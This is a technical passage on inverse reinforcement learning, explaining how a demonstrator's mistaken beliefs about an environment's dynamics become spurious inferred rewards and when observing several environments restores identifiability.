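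With two actions, swapping their believed effects is enough, as the two-door example showed. A similar change of beliefs works for any number of actions, even if the reward may depend only on the state. Let v_max and v_min be the highest and lowest values that the first person gives to any state. Whenever the first person expects an action to lead to an average next value of x, let a second person believe that the same action leads to states where the average of v is v_max + v_min − x. That number lies between v_min and v_max, so some mixture of the best and worst states has that average. Give the second person the value function −v. The second person then expects each action to have an average next value of x − v_max − v_min, which differs from x only by a constant. The two people therefore choose identically, even though they rank the states in opposite orders.

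Armstrong and Mindermann give an example of this kind, although they use it to make a different point. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, three kings and two tens. Only one of the 990 hands Bob could hold beats hers, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. If she wants the money, she relied on the odds. If she wants to charm Bob by letting him win big, she inferred from his confident betting that he had the better hand. The two rewards are exact negatives in this situation. Alice reasons well under both explanations, which differ only in her reward and her estimate of Bob's cards.

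Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that inspecting Alice's decision procedure might resolve the ambiguity. One version calls when the cards put her chance of winning above a half, and the other calls when Bob's behaviour puts it below a half. Inspection helps only if the inspector knows what the internal variables stand for. In a later talk, Armstrong described an agent in which knowledge and preferences both feed into action, and noted that without labels, either part could be the knowledge. Daniel Filan objected from the audience that something in the head isn't a preference just because it affects decisions. Armstrong agreed, and said that knowing the agent's layout rules out a great many possibilities but leaves too many.

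Some other restrictions on the planner do prevent a reversal. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) assumes only that the demonstrator is a "no-regret" learner, meaning that its average shortfall from the best policy shrinks towards zero over time. The observer can then recover the preferred action in each state but, in general, nothing else about the reward. When beliefs are unrestricted, the observer can't recover even that, because a planner with false beliefs can keep choosing the wrong door forever.

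## How assuming accurate beliefs turns mistakes into preferences

Most inverse reinforcement learning algorithms assume that the demonstrator's beliefs about the world are accurate. They take the consequences of each action from the true dynamics, or from recorded transitions, and infer only the reward. Because some reward fits whatever the demonstrator does, a mistaken belief changes the inferred reward rather than worsening the fit.

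### Where the standard methods use the true dynamics

Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2010, uses the softmax model. The reward is a weighted sum of features, measurable properties such as the length of a road, and the algorithm searches for the weights. Rawat and Rust describe each round as two passes and an update. The backward pass solves the soft Bellman equation using the current weights, which gives a policy. The forward pass computes how much of each feature that policy would accumulate. The algorithm then raises the weight of any feature the demonstrator accumulated more of than the policy would, lowers the others, and repeats until the totals match.

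Both passes use the same transition probabilities. The forward pass needs the true ones because it predicts what will happen, but the backward pass represents the demonstrator's planning, so it should use the ones the demonstrator believes. A learner that uses the true probabilities in both passes can still predict behavior well. For example, a driver who wrongly expects a jam on a bridge avoids it every day, and the learner can predict that equally well by assuming the driver dislikes bridges. Ziebart and colleagues predicted nearly 80% of the routes that Pittsburgh taxi drivers took in held-out data, but that accuracy doesn't show that the drivers' beliefs were correct.

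Bayesian methods, which began with Ramachandran and Amir in 2007, return a probability distribution over rewards. They score a candidate reward by computing the optimal Q values under the given transition probabilities, then calculating how likely a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator would be to take the recorded actions. The distribution covers only uncertainty about the reward, because it is computed on the assumption that the demonstrator's beliefs are accurate. If those beliefs are false, more data can make the learner more confident in the wrong reward.

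Adversarial methods need no explicit model of the dynamics, because the imitator trains on samples from the actual environment, which already reflect them. In adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, the classifier's score is a reward g(s, a) plus a shaping term γh(s′) − h(s), where s′ is the state that actually came next. The function h is meant to absorb future value, but it does so under the true transition probabilities, so any future value the demonstrator wrongly expected remains in g.

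Rawat and Rust point out that all such "model-free" methods implicitly assume accurate beliefs. One of their examples is a study by Lee and colleagues, who estimated readers' tastes in serialised fiction from whether they went on to the next chapter. If readers regularly expected better chapters than they got, the method would record their optimism as enjoyment of reading, because it uses the chapters that actually followed rather than the ones readers expected.

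Economists make the same substitution openly and call it rational expectations. They may estimate the transition probabilities from the records first and then plug them into the model of choice, or estimate both together. Either way, the estimated probabilities replace all 360 unknown beliefs in the problem with ten states and four actions. Rawat and Rust call rational expectations "a strong identifying assumption", meaning that it selects one answer when the data alone allow several. If the reward is unrestricted, choices alone cannot test the assumption.

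### The spurious reward

The size of the resulting error follows from the formula for the rewards that fit a policy. Let r be the demonstrator's true reward and v its value function under its own beliefs P̂. Then

λ log π(a | s) = r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P̂(s′ | s, a) v(s′) − v(s)

A learner that assumes P can return any reward of the form

r_fit(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + w(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) w(s′)

where w is the value function that the learner attributes to the demonstrator. Substitute the first line into the second and write w as v − Φ. The result is

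r_fit(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ [P̂(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a)] v(s′) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The last two terms are a shaping term under P, which changes no behaviour as long as P holds. The first sum is the spurious reward. It equals the future value that the demonstrator expects from an action minus the future value that the action really brings, both measured by the demonstrator's own v. The learner books the difference as a liking for the action. Undue pessimism becomes a dislike in the same way, as with the driver and the bridge. (If the reward also depends on the next state, the false probabilities distort the expected immediate reward as well, and that error joins the spurious term.)

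Small mistakes can produce large spurious rewards when the discount factor γ is close to 1. If the demonstrator assigns a fraction D of the probability to the wrong next states, the spurious reward is at most γD times the gap in value between the best and worst states. With γ = 0.99 and real rewards between 0 and 1, that gap can reach 100. Misplacing 1% of the probability can then add 0.99 to an action's reward, almost the full range of real rewards.

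The fitted reward is harmless only if the demonstrator's false belief did not change its behaviour. By construction, the fitted reward reproduces the observed policy under P. The true reward under P produces the policy the demonstrator would follow with corrected beliefs. Rewards that give the same softmax policy under the same dynamics differ only by shaping, so the fitted reward is equivalent to the true one if and only if these two policies are the same. This happens, for example, when someone confuses two rooms they like equally well.

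Other belief errors distort the inferred strength of a preference but not its direction. A library lover in the two-door corridor who is only 90% sure of the correct layout must value the library 1.925 more than the café to go left 80% of the time. A learner that assumes this person is certain of the layout infers a gap of 1.54, which is too small but has the right sign.

### The two doors again

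For the coffee drinker who has the rooms swapped, the spurious reward is 0.9 × 1.54 = 1.386 for the left door and −1.386 for the right. Without shaping, the learner concludes that this person prefers the café, knows that it is on the right, and usually goes left anyway because they value the left door 2.77 more than the right. Shaping lets the learner replace this preference between doors with a preference between rooms. The table gives three of the resulting rewards, which all predict that the person goes left 80% of the time in the original building. The last column gives their predictions for a building where the café really is on the left.

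| Fitted reward | Extra reward for the left door | v(library) − v(café) | Predicted share going left in the new building |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 2.77 | −1.54 | 98% |
| Rooms equally good | 1.386 | 0 | 80% |
| Doors equally good | 0 | 1.54 | 20% |

If correctly informed, the person would go left 80% of the time in the new building. The middle reward predicts this only by accident, since it assigns no value to coffee. A learner that lets rewards depend only on the state must choose the bottom row, and so infers the opposite of the person's preference.

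In the original building, a machine that maximises any of the three rewards repeats the mistake more consistently than the person did, because it goes left every time. In a new building, the outcome depends on which fitted reward the learner happened to pick. If it picked the bottom one, a robot that knows the new layout perfectly will go to the library and bring a book.

### When a wrong model does no harm

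Swapped rooms are a gross error, and a learner might hope that slightly wrong beliefs lead to slightly wrong rewards. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out exactly which errors in a model of behaviour are tolerable. In their framework, a model is a function from rewards to policies. The learner assumes a model f, while the demonstrator actually follows g. They call f robust to g under four conditions:

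1. Whenever f with one reward and g with another produce the same policy, the two rewards are equivalent.
2. Every policy that g can produce is one that f can produce.
3. When f is correct, it identifies the reward up to equivalence.
4. The two models differ, since otherwise there is no error to tolerate.

"Equivalent" can mean that the two rewards have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order.

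Except in trivially small problems, the model of a perfect maximiser is not robust to any error in its assumptions. If the learner needs the correct ranking of policies, both softmax models tolerate only a wrong noise level. If the learner needs only the optimal policies, the Boltzmann-rational model tolerates any demonstrator who takes every action at least sometimes and takes the truly best actions most often. By this standard, false beliefs do no harm as long as the demonstrator's most frequent action in each state is still the best one, which is not true of the coffee drinker at the left door.

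Skalse and Abate prove a much more negative result for beliefs about transitions. They measure the distance between rewards on a scale from 0 to 1 that ignores units and shaping, where a reward and its opposite are 1 apart. If the assumed transition function differs from the demonstrator's at all, however slightly and even in a single state, none of the three standard models can guarantee an error below 0.5. An error of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the two rewards, treated as vectors.

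Suppose someone is offered a bet and values winning at +1, losing at −1 and declining at 0. They think they have a 51% chance of winning, but the real chance is 49%. By their own estimate, the bet is worth 0.02, so with λ = 1 they accept it slightly more than half the time. To a learner that assumes they know the real odds, they appear to favour a losing bet. The only stakes that fit are −1 for winning and +1 for losing, so the learner infers that they want to lose. A mistake of two percentage points about the odds has exactly reversed the inferred goal. For a smaller mistake, one can adjust the prizes so that break-even again falls between the true and believed odds.

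The general proof uses a gambler who wrongly thinks a bet is fair. The gambler is indifferent to the bet whether they love winning or love losing, so their choices are the same in both cases. Under the true odds, the two goals would lead to opposite choices. Skalse and Abate show that such pairs of goals exist for every difference in beliefs and are the maximum distance of 1 apart. Whichever goal the learner infers is therefore at least 0.5 away from one of the pair.

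These examples need a reward that depends on the next state, here on winning or losing. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that if rewards depend only on the state and action, the proof no longer works and a model may tolerate some error in the transition function. The limit on D times the value gap then applies, so a small enough error in beliefs has a small effect on each action's reward. But the Boltzmann-rational learner still gets the ranking of policies exactly right only if the false belief affects behaviour just as a different noise level would.

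A small absolute error can also hide the preference that the learner is looking for. Suppose a driver values reaching a hospital at 1,000 and finds the coastal road more pleasant by 1. If they overestimate the chance of getting through on the inland road by 0.2 percentage points, the spurious reward for that road is about 2. This is tiny compared with 1,000, but it outweighs the driver's actual preference, so the learner infers that they find the inland road more pleasant.

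Small errors in the observed policy can also lead to large errors in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate prove that for any model in which policies vary continuously with rewards, two policies can be almost identical while the rewards behind them are opposites. This happens most simply when rewards are near zero, because the demonstrator then acts almost at random whatever it prefers. Requiring rewards to have some minimum size doesn't help, because adding a large shaping term makes a reward large without changing any choice.

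### A worst case and a bound on the average

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also begin with a worst case but reach a more hopeful conclusion. They assume that the form of the reward is known and that the learner must infer only some parameters θ, such as the value of reaching a goal. The learner picks the θ that makes the recorded actions most probable under the policy it assumes the demonstrator follows. They measure the error in this assumed policy with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the real and assumed probabilities of the demonstrator's actions, which is zero when the two policies agree.

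Hong and colleagues' worst case applies to continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel. For any set of recorded actions and any assumed policy, they construct a demonstrator whose policy is as close to the assumed one as desired, in every state and for every θ, and for whom each recorded action is the most likely choice. The learner's estimate is still far off. They place a very narrow window around each recorded action and raise the demonstrator's probability density inside the windows, but only for one distant value of θ. The windows are so narrow that the two policies barely differ overall, but they contain all the data, so a learner with the correct model would have chosen the distant value.

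In their illustration, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and θ says which end they prefer. The record consists of one choice, the number 1, and the learner concludes that θ is about 1. The actual demonstrator has a θ near 0 and a peculiar quirk that multiplies the density around that one choice by a billion. (The theorem puts the squared error above half of the largest squared distance between candidates. If the learner's estimate is in the middle of the range, the error cannot exceed a quarter, so the stated constant is too high.)

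The construction fixes the data first and then designs a person to mislead the learner about those data. Real people don't have biases centred on precisely the actions that someone will later record. Hong and colleagues therefore turn to the average over datasets that a given demonstrator would produce, and prove that

average of ‖θ_fit − θ‖² ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

where the average divergence covers the states that the demonstrator visits. The bound requires a unique best-fitting θ under the correct model. It also requires both policies to be "strongly log-concave", meaning that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of θ, curves downwards at a rate of at least c everywhere. Roughly, an action that loses appeal as θ rises must not regain it later. That sounds natural, but they give a three-by-three grid in which moving up is best when θ is between 0 and 4 or between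 6 and 10, and not in between.

For a demonstrator with false beliefs about transitions, they add a second bound:

average divergence ≤ 2 |A| R_max Δ_P / (1 − γ)²

Here |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest possible size of a reward, and Δ_P is the largest total difference between believed and assumed next-state probabilities for any action. Together, the two bounds imply that the upper limit on the squared error shrinks in proportion to Δ_P, so halving Δ_P lowers the limit on the distance itself by only about 29%.

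The upper bound can be very high. With the settings of the paper's gridworld (five actions, a top reward of 3 and γ = 0.98), the factor in front of Δ_P is 75,000. If the demonstrator misjudges the chance of slipping by one percentage point, Δ_P is 0.02 and the bound on average divergence is 1,500. No two policies in that gridworld could differ so much. The bound supports the claim that better models of beliefs help in the long run, but it doesn't show that the error is small in a particular case.

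### Gridworlds and a lunar lander

The evidence that errors stay moderate comes from experiments by Hong and colleagues, who built three gridworlds of eight by four squares. The goal gives a reward of 3, lava squares trap the agent with a reward of 0, and a waypoint traps it with a reward of 1 per step. On 30% of moves, the agent goes in a different direction from the one it chose. The simulated demonstrator has an illusion of control and underestimates how often this happens, so it heads past the lava for the distant goal in cases where stopping at the waypoint would be wiser. A learner that assumes the demonstrator knows the true 30% can explain this choice only by inferring a higher reward for the goal.

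The learner tried 64 values between 1 and 4 for that reward, using exact visiting frequencies instead of sampled data. As the demonstrator's belief moved further from the truth, the divergence between policies and the reward error both grew, though the reward error grew less than proportionally. In one of the three layouts, the reward error rose much faster with the belief error than in the other two. The divergence also rose faster there, so it was a better warning sign of reward error than the size of the false belief.

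The second environment was Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad. The learner had to infer the pad's horizontal position, as a fraction of the screen's width, from 32 options. The simulated demonstrator misjudged how strongly the engines accelerate the craft and tended to stop short of the pad. Assuming the demonstrator's beliefs are accurate means treating the place where the craft comes down as the place where the demonstrator wanted to land. Across ten datasets of 10,000 observations each, the error in the inferred position again rose with the divergence, without sudden jumps. The same pattern held for demonstrators who had not finished learning the game.

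Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing a simplified version. The players did not allow enough for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the pooled recordings and treated it as the true human policy. They then gave the learner assumed models that mixed this policy with near-optimal play in varying proportions. The reward error shrank as the human policy's share of the mixture grew.

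This last result is weaker than it looks, because the improved models mix in increasing amounts of the true human policy, and the final model is that policy itself. A researcher who models people's false beliefs doesn't have the true policy to mix in, and a model may improve in one respect while getting worse in another. Work by Reddy, Dragan and Levine, which Hong and colleagues cite, provides more direct evidence. In that work, learning the demonstrator's internal dynamics improved the inferred reward.

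The experiments also limit how wrong the learner can be, because the reward in each has only one unknown number, restricted to a range that contains the true value. The learner cannot infer that the agent likes lava, or that the pilot enjoys firing the left engine. An unrestricted reward has a separate number for every state and action, and the spurious term can alter each of them.

### Why both results hold

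Skalse and Abate criticise the more hopeful analysis because a unique best-fitting reward is rare in practice, strong log-concavity is hard to interpret, and the distance between parameters is a poor measure of whether two rewards lead to the same behaviour. For example, rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 are close together but lead to opposite actions, and adding a large shaping term changes a reward greatly without changing the actions it leads to. The uniqueness assumption matters most for their own theorem, because their proof depends on pairs of goals that produce identical behaviour under the demonstrator's beliefs, and the assumption excludes such pairs.

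The two analyses do not contradict each other, even where all the assumptions hold. The bet at 51% and 49% meets the conditions of the linear bound if the unknown θ is the value of winning, the value of losing is −θ, and θ lies between −1 and 1. The real person accepts the bet about 50.5% of the time, and the learner's model predicts 49.5% for the same θ, so the divergence is only 0.0002. But the person's choices hardly depend on θ because the odds are nearly even, so c is only about 0.0001. The bound on the squared error is therefore 2/0.0001 × 0.0002 = 4. The true θ is 1 and the inferred one is −1, so the actual squared error is also 4, and the bound holds even though the learner has inferred the opposite of the person's preference.

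The constant c measures how strongly the demonstrator's choices respond to the quantity the learner wants to know. A slightly wrong belief moves the estimate only slightly when this response is strong, but can move it across the whole range when the response is weak. Skalse and Abate's theorem covers every possible reward, including those for which the response vanishes. Before relying on a fitted reward, a learner can check for this problem by varying the parameter in its assumed model and seeing how much the predicted behaviour changes.

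## Whether several environments restore identification

Watching a person walk down one corridor doesn't show whether they like the room at the end or mistakenly believe that the room they like is there. A learner might do better by watching the same person in several buildings, where the same actions lead to different places. Several theorems support this idea, and in many problems two environments are enough to determine the reward up to a constant. But these theorems all assume that the demonstrator knows how each environment works.

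### Environments built to order

Amin and Singh distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. Representational ambiguity is between rewards that lead to the same behaviour in every possible environment, such as those that differ only in their units. Experiments can't remove this ambiguity and don't need to. Experimental ambiguity is between rewards that agree in the environments observed so far but would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. In one of their mazes, an agent always walks to square x. It may value only x, or it may also value square y a little and pass through y when that adds no steps. Moving some walls distinguishes these cases. If the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four, then it values y, and the learner can start to compare the values of x and y.

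Now suppose the learner can set the transition probabilities at will. The agent is a perfect maximiser whose reward R(s) depends only on the state, scaled so that the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1. Amin and Singh give a procedure that finds the reward of each of d states to within ε, using a number of environments that grows only as log(d/ε):

1. The learner arranges the states in pairs. In each pair, one action stays put and the other moves to the partner state, so the agent's choice reveals which state it prefers. One environment holds d/2 such pairs, and each round halves the number of candidates for the best state. The learner finds the worst state in the same way.
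2. In every other state s, one action stays in s for good. The other is a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. The agent is indifferent when R(s) = 1 − α. The learner closes in on that α by repeated halving, for all states at once.

With 100 states and a precision of 0.01, each search takes about seven environments, so 21 are enough.

Few experimenters have this much freedom. For a learner limited to a fixed set of environments, Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule that always picks the environment with the largest guaranteed reduction in the volume of candidate rewards. They prove that this rule nearly matches the best possible strategy if it can use more environments, by a logarithmic factor. They tested the approach on simulated 10-by-10 mazes in which one square had a reward of 10 and five had a reward of 1. When the learner saw only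 one maze, the largest error for any square was above 5, even with the best of 100 mazes and ten settings of the fitting method.

### The rank test for two environments

A softmax demonstrator reveals more per environment than a perfect maximiser, because the frequencies of its choices show how strongly it prefers one action to another. Let P¹ and P² be the true dynamics of two environments with the same states, actions and reward, and suppose the demonstrator knows both. Its policy and value function are π¹ and v¹ in one environment, and π² and v² in the other. The formula for the rewards that fit a policy now applies twice:

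r(s, a) = λ log π¹(a | s) + v¹(s) − γ Σₛ′ P¹(s′ | s, a) v¹(s′)

r(s, a) = λ log π²(a | s) + v²(s) − γ Σₛ′ P²(s′ | s, a) v²(s′)

Subtracting one line from the other eliminates the reward:

[v¹(s) − γ Σₛ′ P¹(s′ | s, a) v¹(s′)] − [v²(s) − γ Σₛ′ P²(s′ | s, a) v²(s′)] = λ log [π²(a | s)/π¹(a | s)]

The learner can measure the right side. The left side is linear in the 2|S| unknown values, and each of the |S||A| state-action pairs gives one equation. Once the learner has solved for v¹, the top line gives the reward.

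Cao and colleagues call two environments "value-distinguishing" if the left side is zero everywhere only when v¹ or v² is constant. They prove that for such environments, either no reward fits both policies or exactly one does, up to an added constant. The difference between any two solutions of the equations solves the same equations with the right side set to zero, so by the definition, it must be constant.

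The definition is hard to check directly. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with a test that a computer can run. For each action a, let P¹ₐ and P²ₐ be the matrices of next-state probabilities, and let I be the identity matrix. Stack the blocks

[ I − γP¹ₐ  −(I − γP²ₐ) ]

on top of each other, one for each action. The result has |S||A| rows and 2|S| columns. Its rank is the number of independent constraints that the equations place on the unknown values. The rank can never reach 2|S|, because adding the same constant to v¹ and v² leaves the left side unchanged. Rolland and colleagues prove that behaviour in the two environments identifies the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2|S| − 1. The same test works for two demonstrators who share an environment but discount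 the future differently. In 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and five actions, the rank was 35 every time, exactly as required.

The test fails, for any number of environments, when part of the state evolves regardless of what anyone does. For example, a person may love sunshine, but their choices can't reveal this because no action affects the weather. Rolland and colleagues show that a learner can often predict behaviour without identifying the reward. Adding a third environment adds |S| unknown values. If it raises the rank by exactly |S|, its equations determine only those values and don't constrain the reward further, so every reward that fits the first two environments already predicts the right behaviour in the third. In a gridworld with 400 states and a changing wind, four environments with different winds were enough to predict behaviour under a new wind, although the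 learner never identified the reward.

Learners usually estimate the transition probabilities from data, and a small error can change a matrix's rank. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a safety margin. If ε bounds the error in each estimated transition matrix, the second-smallest singular value of the stacked matrix must exceed εγ√(2|A|) (the smallest corresponds to the harmless constant). This margin covers the learner's mistakes about the environment but not the demonstrator's.

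### Environments that barely differ

Two environments can pass the rank test and still provide almost no information about the reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, construct an example with two states and two actions. The expert's reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. In the first environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the expert does. In the second, that probability is 0.25, except that action 0 in state 0 raises it by a small amount β. The pair passes the rank test for any β above zero, but the opposite reward still explains the expert's behavior perfectly in the first environment and almost perfectly in the second. A policy trained on that opposite reward does very badly in a new environment where actions have more effect.

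With β = 0.02, γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, the expert takes action 0 in state 0 about 49.55% of the time under the true reward and about 50.45% of the time under the opposite reward. This frequency is the only evidence about which state the expert prefers. A learner would need about 50,000 observed choices to be reasonably sure whether it is above or below 50%. A small false belief would do the same damage no matter how much data the learner had, as it did with the bet at 51% and 49%.

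Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no rank test with an angle. Each environment has its own set of shaping terms that leave behaviour unchanged, and a learner who has seen two environments can rule out any term that is not in both sets. The rank test determines whether the sets share anything except constants. The angle between the sets measures how close they are to sharing more, and a larger angle gives a stronger guarantee that the reward will carry over to other environments.

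Economists face a similar problem in markets, where a firm's payoff also depends on its rivals. In *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, Liu and Lin (2026) prove that when the payoff can depend on rivals in any way, a learner needs at least two transition laws and several different patterns of rival behaviour. With two states and one rival who can enter or stay out, the minimum is three patterns. Entry rates of 50.0%, 50.1% and 50.2% can satisfy the rank condition for identification but provide very little information about payoffs. Liu and Lin applied their diagnostics to American Airlines and Southwest, on routes where Southwest was active in 95.4% of the quarters, which left little variation to learn from. Even the best-measured payoff difference that depended on Southwest had an uncertainty interval about six times as wide as the whole range of observed behaviour. Narrowing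 the interval to match that range would take about 35 times as much information.

A learner who can choose among environments can avoid the uninformative ones. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used mazes chosen in response to earlier demonstrations, and recovered the locations of all the goal squares and most of the lava. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) adds a guarantee. The expert first demonstrates in each available environment in turn, and the learner then repeatedly picks the environment where behaviour depends most on the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. After the initial phase, the worst shortfall across the available environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many environments there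 are. An extra error can remain in an unfamiliar environment if behaviour there depends on a part of the reward that no available environment reveals.

On sets of 100 random mazes, Villin and colleagues' selection rule without the initial phase needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. It often chose mazes with no route to any goal. An expert who knows that the goals are out of reach wanders evenly through an open maze, and the learner concludes that all the ordinary squares are worth the same. But this conclusion depends on the expert knowing about the walls. An expert who still expects a way through will head for it, and the learner will infer that the expert likes the squares or moves along the way. Villin and colleagues extend their guarantee to imperfect experts by adding an error proportional to how far the expert falls short of the best policy,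 which is much less reassuring when the expert has misjudged the maze than when the expert is slightly clumsy.

### When beliefs can differ in every environment

All these results assume that the demonstrator plans with P¹ and P². If the demonstrator plans with beliefs P̂¹ and P̂² instead, and the learner doesn't know them, each new environment adds more unknowns than observations. It adds |S|(|A| − 1) observed choice frequencies and |S||A|(|S| − 1) unknown belief probabilities. With ten states and four actions, and counting the 40 unknown state-action rewards, there are 370 more unknowns than observations after one environment and 700 more after two.

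A construction confirms what this count suggests. Any state can be assigned the highest reward and any other the lowest, with arbitrary rewards in between for the remaining states. If the gap between highest and lowest is large enough, the same reward fits the observed policy in every environment, given suitable beliefs. Under these beliefs, each action leads to the best state with some probability and to the worst state otherwise. Raising that probability makes the action more attractive, so the probability can be tuned for each action until the predicted policy matches the observed one. A gap of (λ/γ) log(1/p) is always enough, where p is the lowest probability that the demonstrator gives to any action in any environment. For p = 0.2, λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, this is 1.79 per step.

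Any ranking of the states therefore remains possible, no matter how many environments the learner observes. Armstrong and Mindermann made the same point about planners of every kind, but here the demonstrator plans perfectly and only its beliefs can vary.

Even the procedure with gambles, which gives the learner total control, depends on the agent having accurate beliefs. Suppose the agent overestimates every chance of ending in the worst state by 0.1. A state worth 0.7 should make it indifferent at α = 0.3, but it becomes indifferent at 0.2, so the learner records a value of 0.8. An agent that always confuses the two actions causes a larger error. It stays when it means to move and gambles when it means to stay, so the learner mistakes the worst state for the best and places every other state on a reversed scale. The learner therefore infers the opposite of the agent's reward, to within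 ε.

### Swapping the doors

In the two-door corridor, the library (A) is on the left and the café (B) on the right. Suppose the owner swaps the two rooms, announces the change and posts a new floor plan. The learner knows both layouts and assumes that the visitors do too. Let L₁ and L₂ be the log-odds of going left before and after the swap. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the learner's model is

L₁ = [extra reward for the left door] + 0.9 [v(A) − v(B)]

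L₂ = [extra reward for the left door] − 0.9 [v(A) − v(B)]

Half the sum of L₁ and L₂ gives the liking for the left door, and half the difference, divided by 0.9, gives the preference between the rooms. Both have a unique answer. (The rank is 4, one short of the required 5, because both layouts send the person out of the corridor at once and so never reveal how much they like being there. A third building where the left door sometimes sticks would settle that too.)

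Four kinds of visitor produce only two patterns of behaviour:

| Visitor | Goes left before the swap | Goes left after the swap | What the learner infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the library and knows both layouts | 80% | 20% | Library better by 1.54 |
| Wants the café and reads every floor plan upside down | 80% | 20% | Library better by 1.54 |
| Wants the library and never notices the swap | 80% | 80% | Left door better by 1.386, rooms equal |
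| Likes the left door, indifferent between rooms | 80% | 80% | Left door better by 1.386, rooms equal |

The visitor who reads plans upside down does respond to the swap, which makes the error hard to see. They update their beliefs with each new plan but always get them backwards. More layouts would not help as long as they misread every plan the same way.

The visitor who missed the announcement appears to choose the left door out of habit. The learner's equations have only one solution for the two contrasts that matter. In that solution, the visitor likes the left door and is indifferent between the rooms, and both conclusions are wrong. If this visitor reads the new plan, they will go left 20% of the time, but the learner will still predict 80%.

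This second error occurs whenever two environments pass the rank test and the demonstrator behaves identically in both because it noticed no difference. The right side of the linear system is then zero, so v¹ and v² must be constant, and the theorem leaves λ log π plus a constant as the only possible reward. In a single environment, this trivial reward is one of many that could explain the behavior.

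### When the answers disagree

Cao and colleagues' theorem allows for the possibility that no reward fits both policies, so the data can test the theorem's assumptions. When the rank is 2|S| − 1, the |S||A| equations include |S||A| − 2|S| + 1 more than the learner needs to find the values. With ten states and four actions, 21 equations are left over. A demonstrator with accurate beliefs satisfies all of them, apart from sampling error. If the data violate them by more than sampling error can explain, at least one assumption is false.

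How much the test can detect depends on which behavior the spare equations constrain. The corridor has two spare equations, and both constrain how people idle in the rooms, so every pair of door frequencies passes. Adding a third building can expose a mistake. Suppose a visitor went left 80% of the time before the swap and 20% after it. The third building has the original layout, but the visitor still goes left only 20% of the time. An accurate visitor would make the same choices there as in the first building, so no reward fits all three buildings if the visitor is assumed to be accurate.

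The learner now knows that the visitor's choices are inconsistent, but not why. The visitor may prefer the library and have misread the third plan, or prefer the café and have misread the first two. Counting mistakes favours the first explanation, but two misread plans are not much less plausible than one. All such comparisons also assume, as Liu and Lin state, that payoffs, the discount factor and the distribution of momentary tastes stay the same across environments. The inconsistency may therefore have nothing to do with mistaken beliefs, since the visitor may simply have given up coffee between environments.

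Restricting the reward makes the test stricter. If people care only about rooms, the left door has no extra reward, and L₂ must equal −L₁. The visitor who never noticed the swap fails this test, because both of their log-odds are 1.386. The learner then rejects its model instead of inferring a preference for one door. The upside-down reader still passes. Comparing environments exposes beliefs that are right in some and wrong in others, or that don't change when the environment does. It can miss an error that transforms every environment in the same way, because such an error may look exactly like a different goal.

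### Assumptions that tie beliefs together

To learn from several environments, the learner needs some assumption about how a person's beliefs in one relate to their beliefs in another. The simplest assumption is that the beliefs are the same everywhere. This leaves fewer unknowns, but the person then follows the same policy everywhere, so additional environments provide no new data. To get new data, the learner has to change something that doesn't affect the beliefs.

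A known payment is one option, and Liu and Lin's model allows for such transfers. Suppose the learner adds a prize to the library that raises its value by 1. In the original building, the library lover who knows the layout now goes left 91% of the time instead of 80%. The café lover who has the rooms backwards expects to find the prize on the right, and their share drops to 62%. The direction of the change reveals which door they associate with the library, provided they believe in the prize and know which room it is in. (Studies that give people several tasks with known rewards in one environment develop the same idea.)

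A learner can also assume that the same few parameters describe a person's mistakes in every environment. In the example with ten states and four actions, the 21 spare equations leave room, by count, for up to 21 such parameters, and each further environment can add up to 30 more equations. But a favourable count is no guarantee. In the corridor, let c describe how well someone reads floor plans, from −1 for certain of the reverse layout to 1 for certain of the true one, and suppose c is the same in both buildings. Then

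L₁ = [extra reward for the left door] + 0.9 c [v(A) − v(B)]

L₂ = [extra reward for the left door] − 0.9 c [v(A) − v(B)]

The two buildings still reveal the person's liking for the left door, but they reveal only the product of c and the preference between the rooms, so this single belief parameter leaves even the direction of that preference undetermined. If the learner assumes that people read plans correctly more often than not, c is positive and the learner can infer the direction but not the strength. It could learn the strength from a third building with glass doors, where everyone can see what is behind them and c is therefore 1. It could then work out c for the other buildings. In this example, one environment where the learner can be sure of the person's beliefs is more useful than any number where it cannot.

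A learner can also assume that people's beliefs become accurate with experience. Rolland and colleagues suggest observing one person in an environment that changes over time, provided the person adapts to the changes. Behaviour just after a change is then the least reliable, so the learner should give more weight to later behaviour. The coffee drinker who walks into the library by mistake finds out at once. If they go left 80% of the time in the first week and 20% in the fourth, while the building stays the same, an unchanging reward with accurate beliefs cannot explain both weeks. The reward inferred from the later behaviour is correct, with the café better by 1.54.

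This works only for mistakes that the person can discover through their own behaviour. The driver who imagines a traffic jam on the bridge rarely crosses it and so seldom sees that the road is clear. That driver's fourth week may be no more informative than the first.

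## Theorems on recovering a world model when the goal is known

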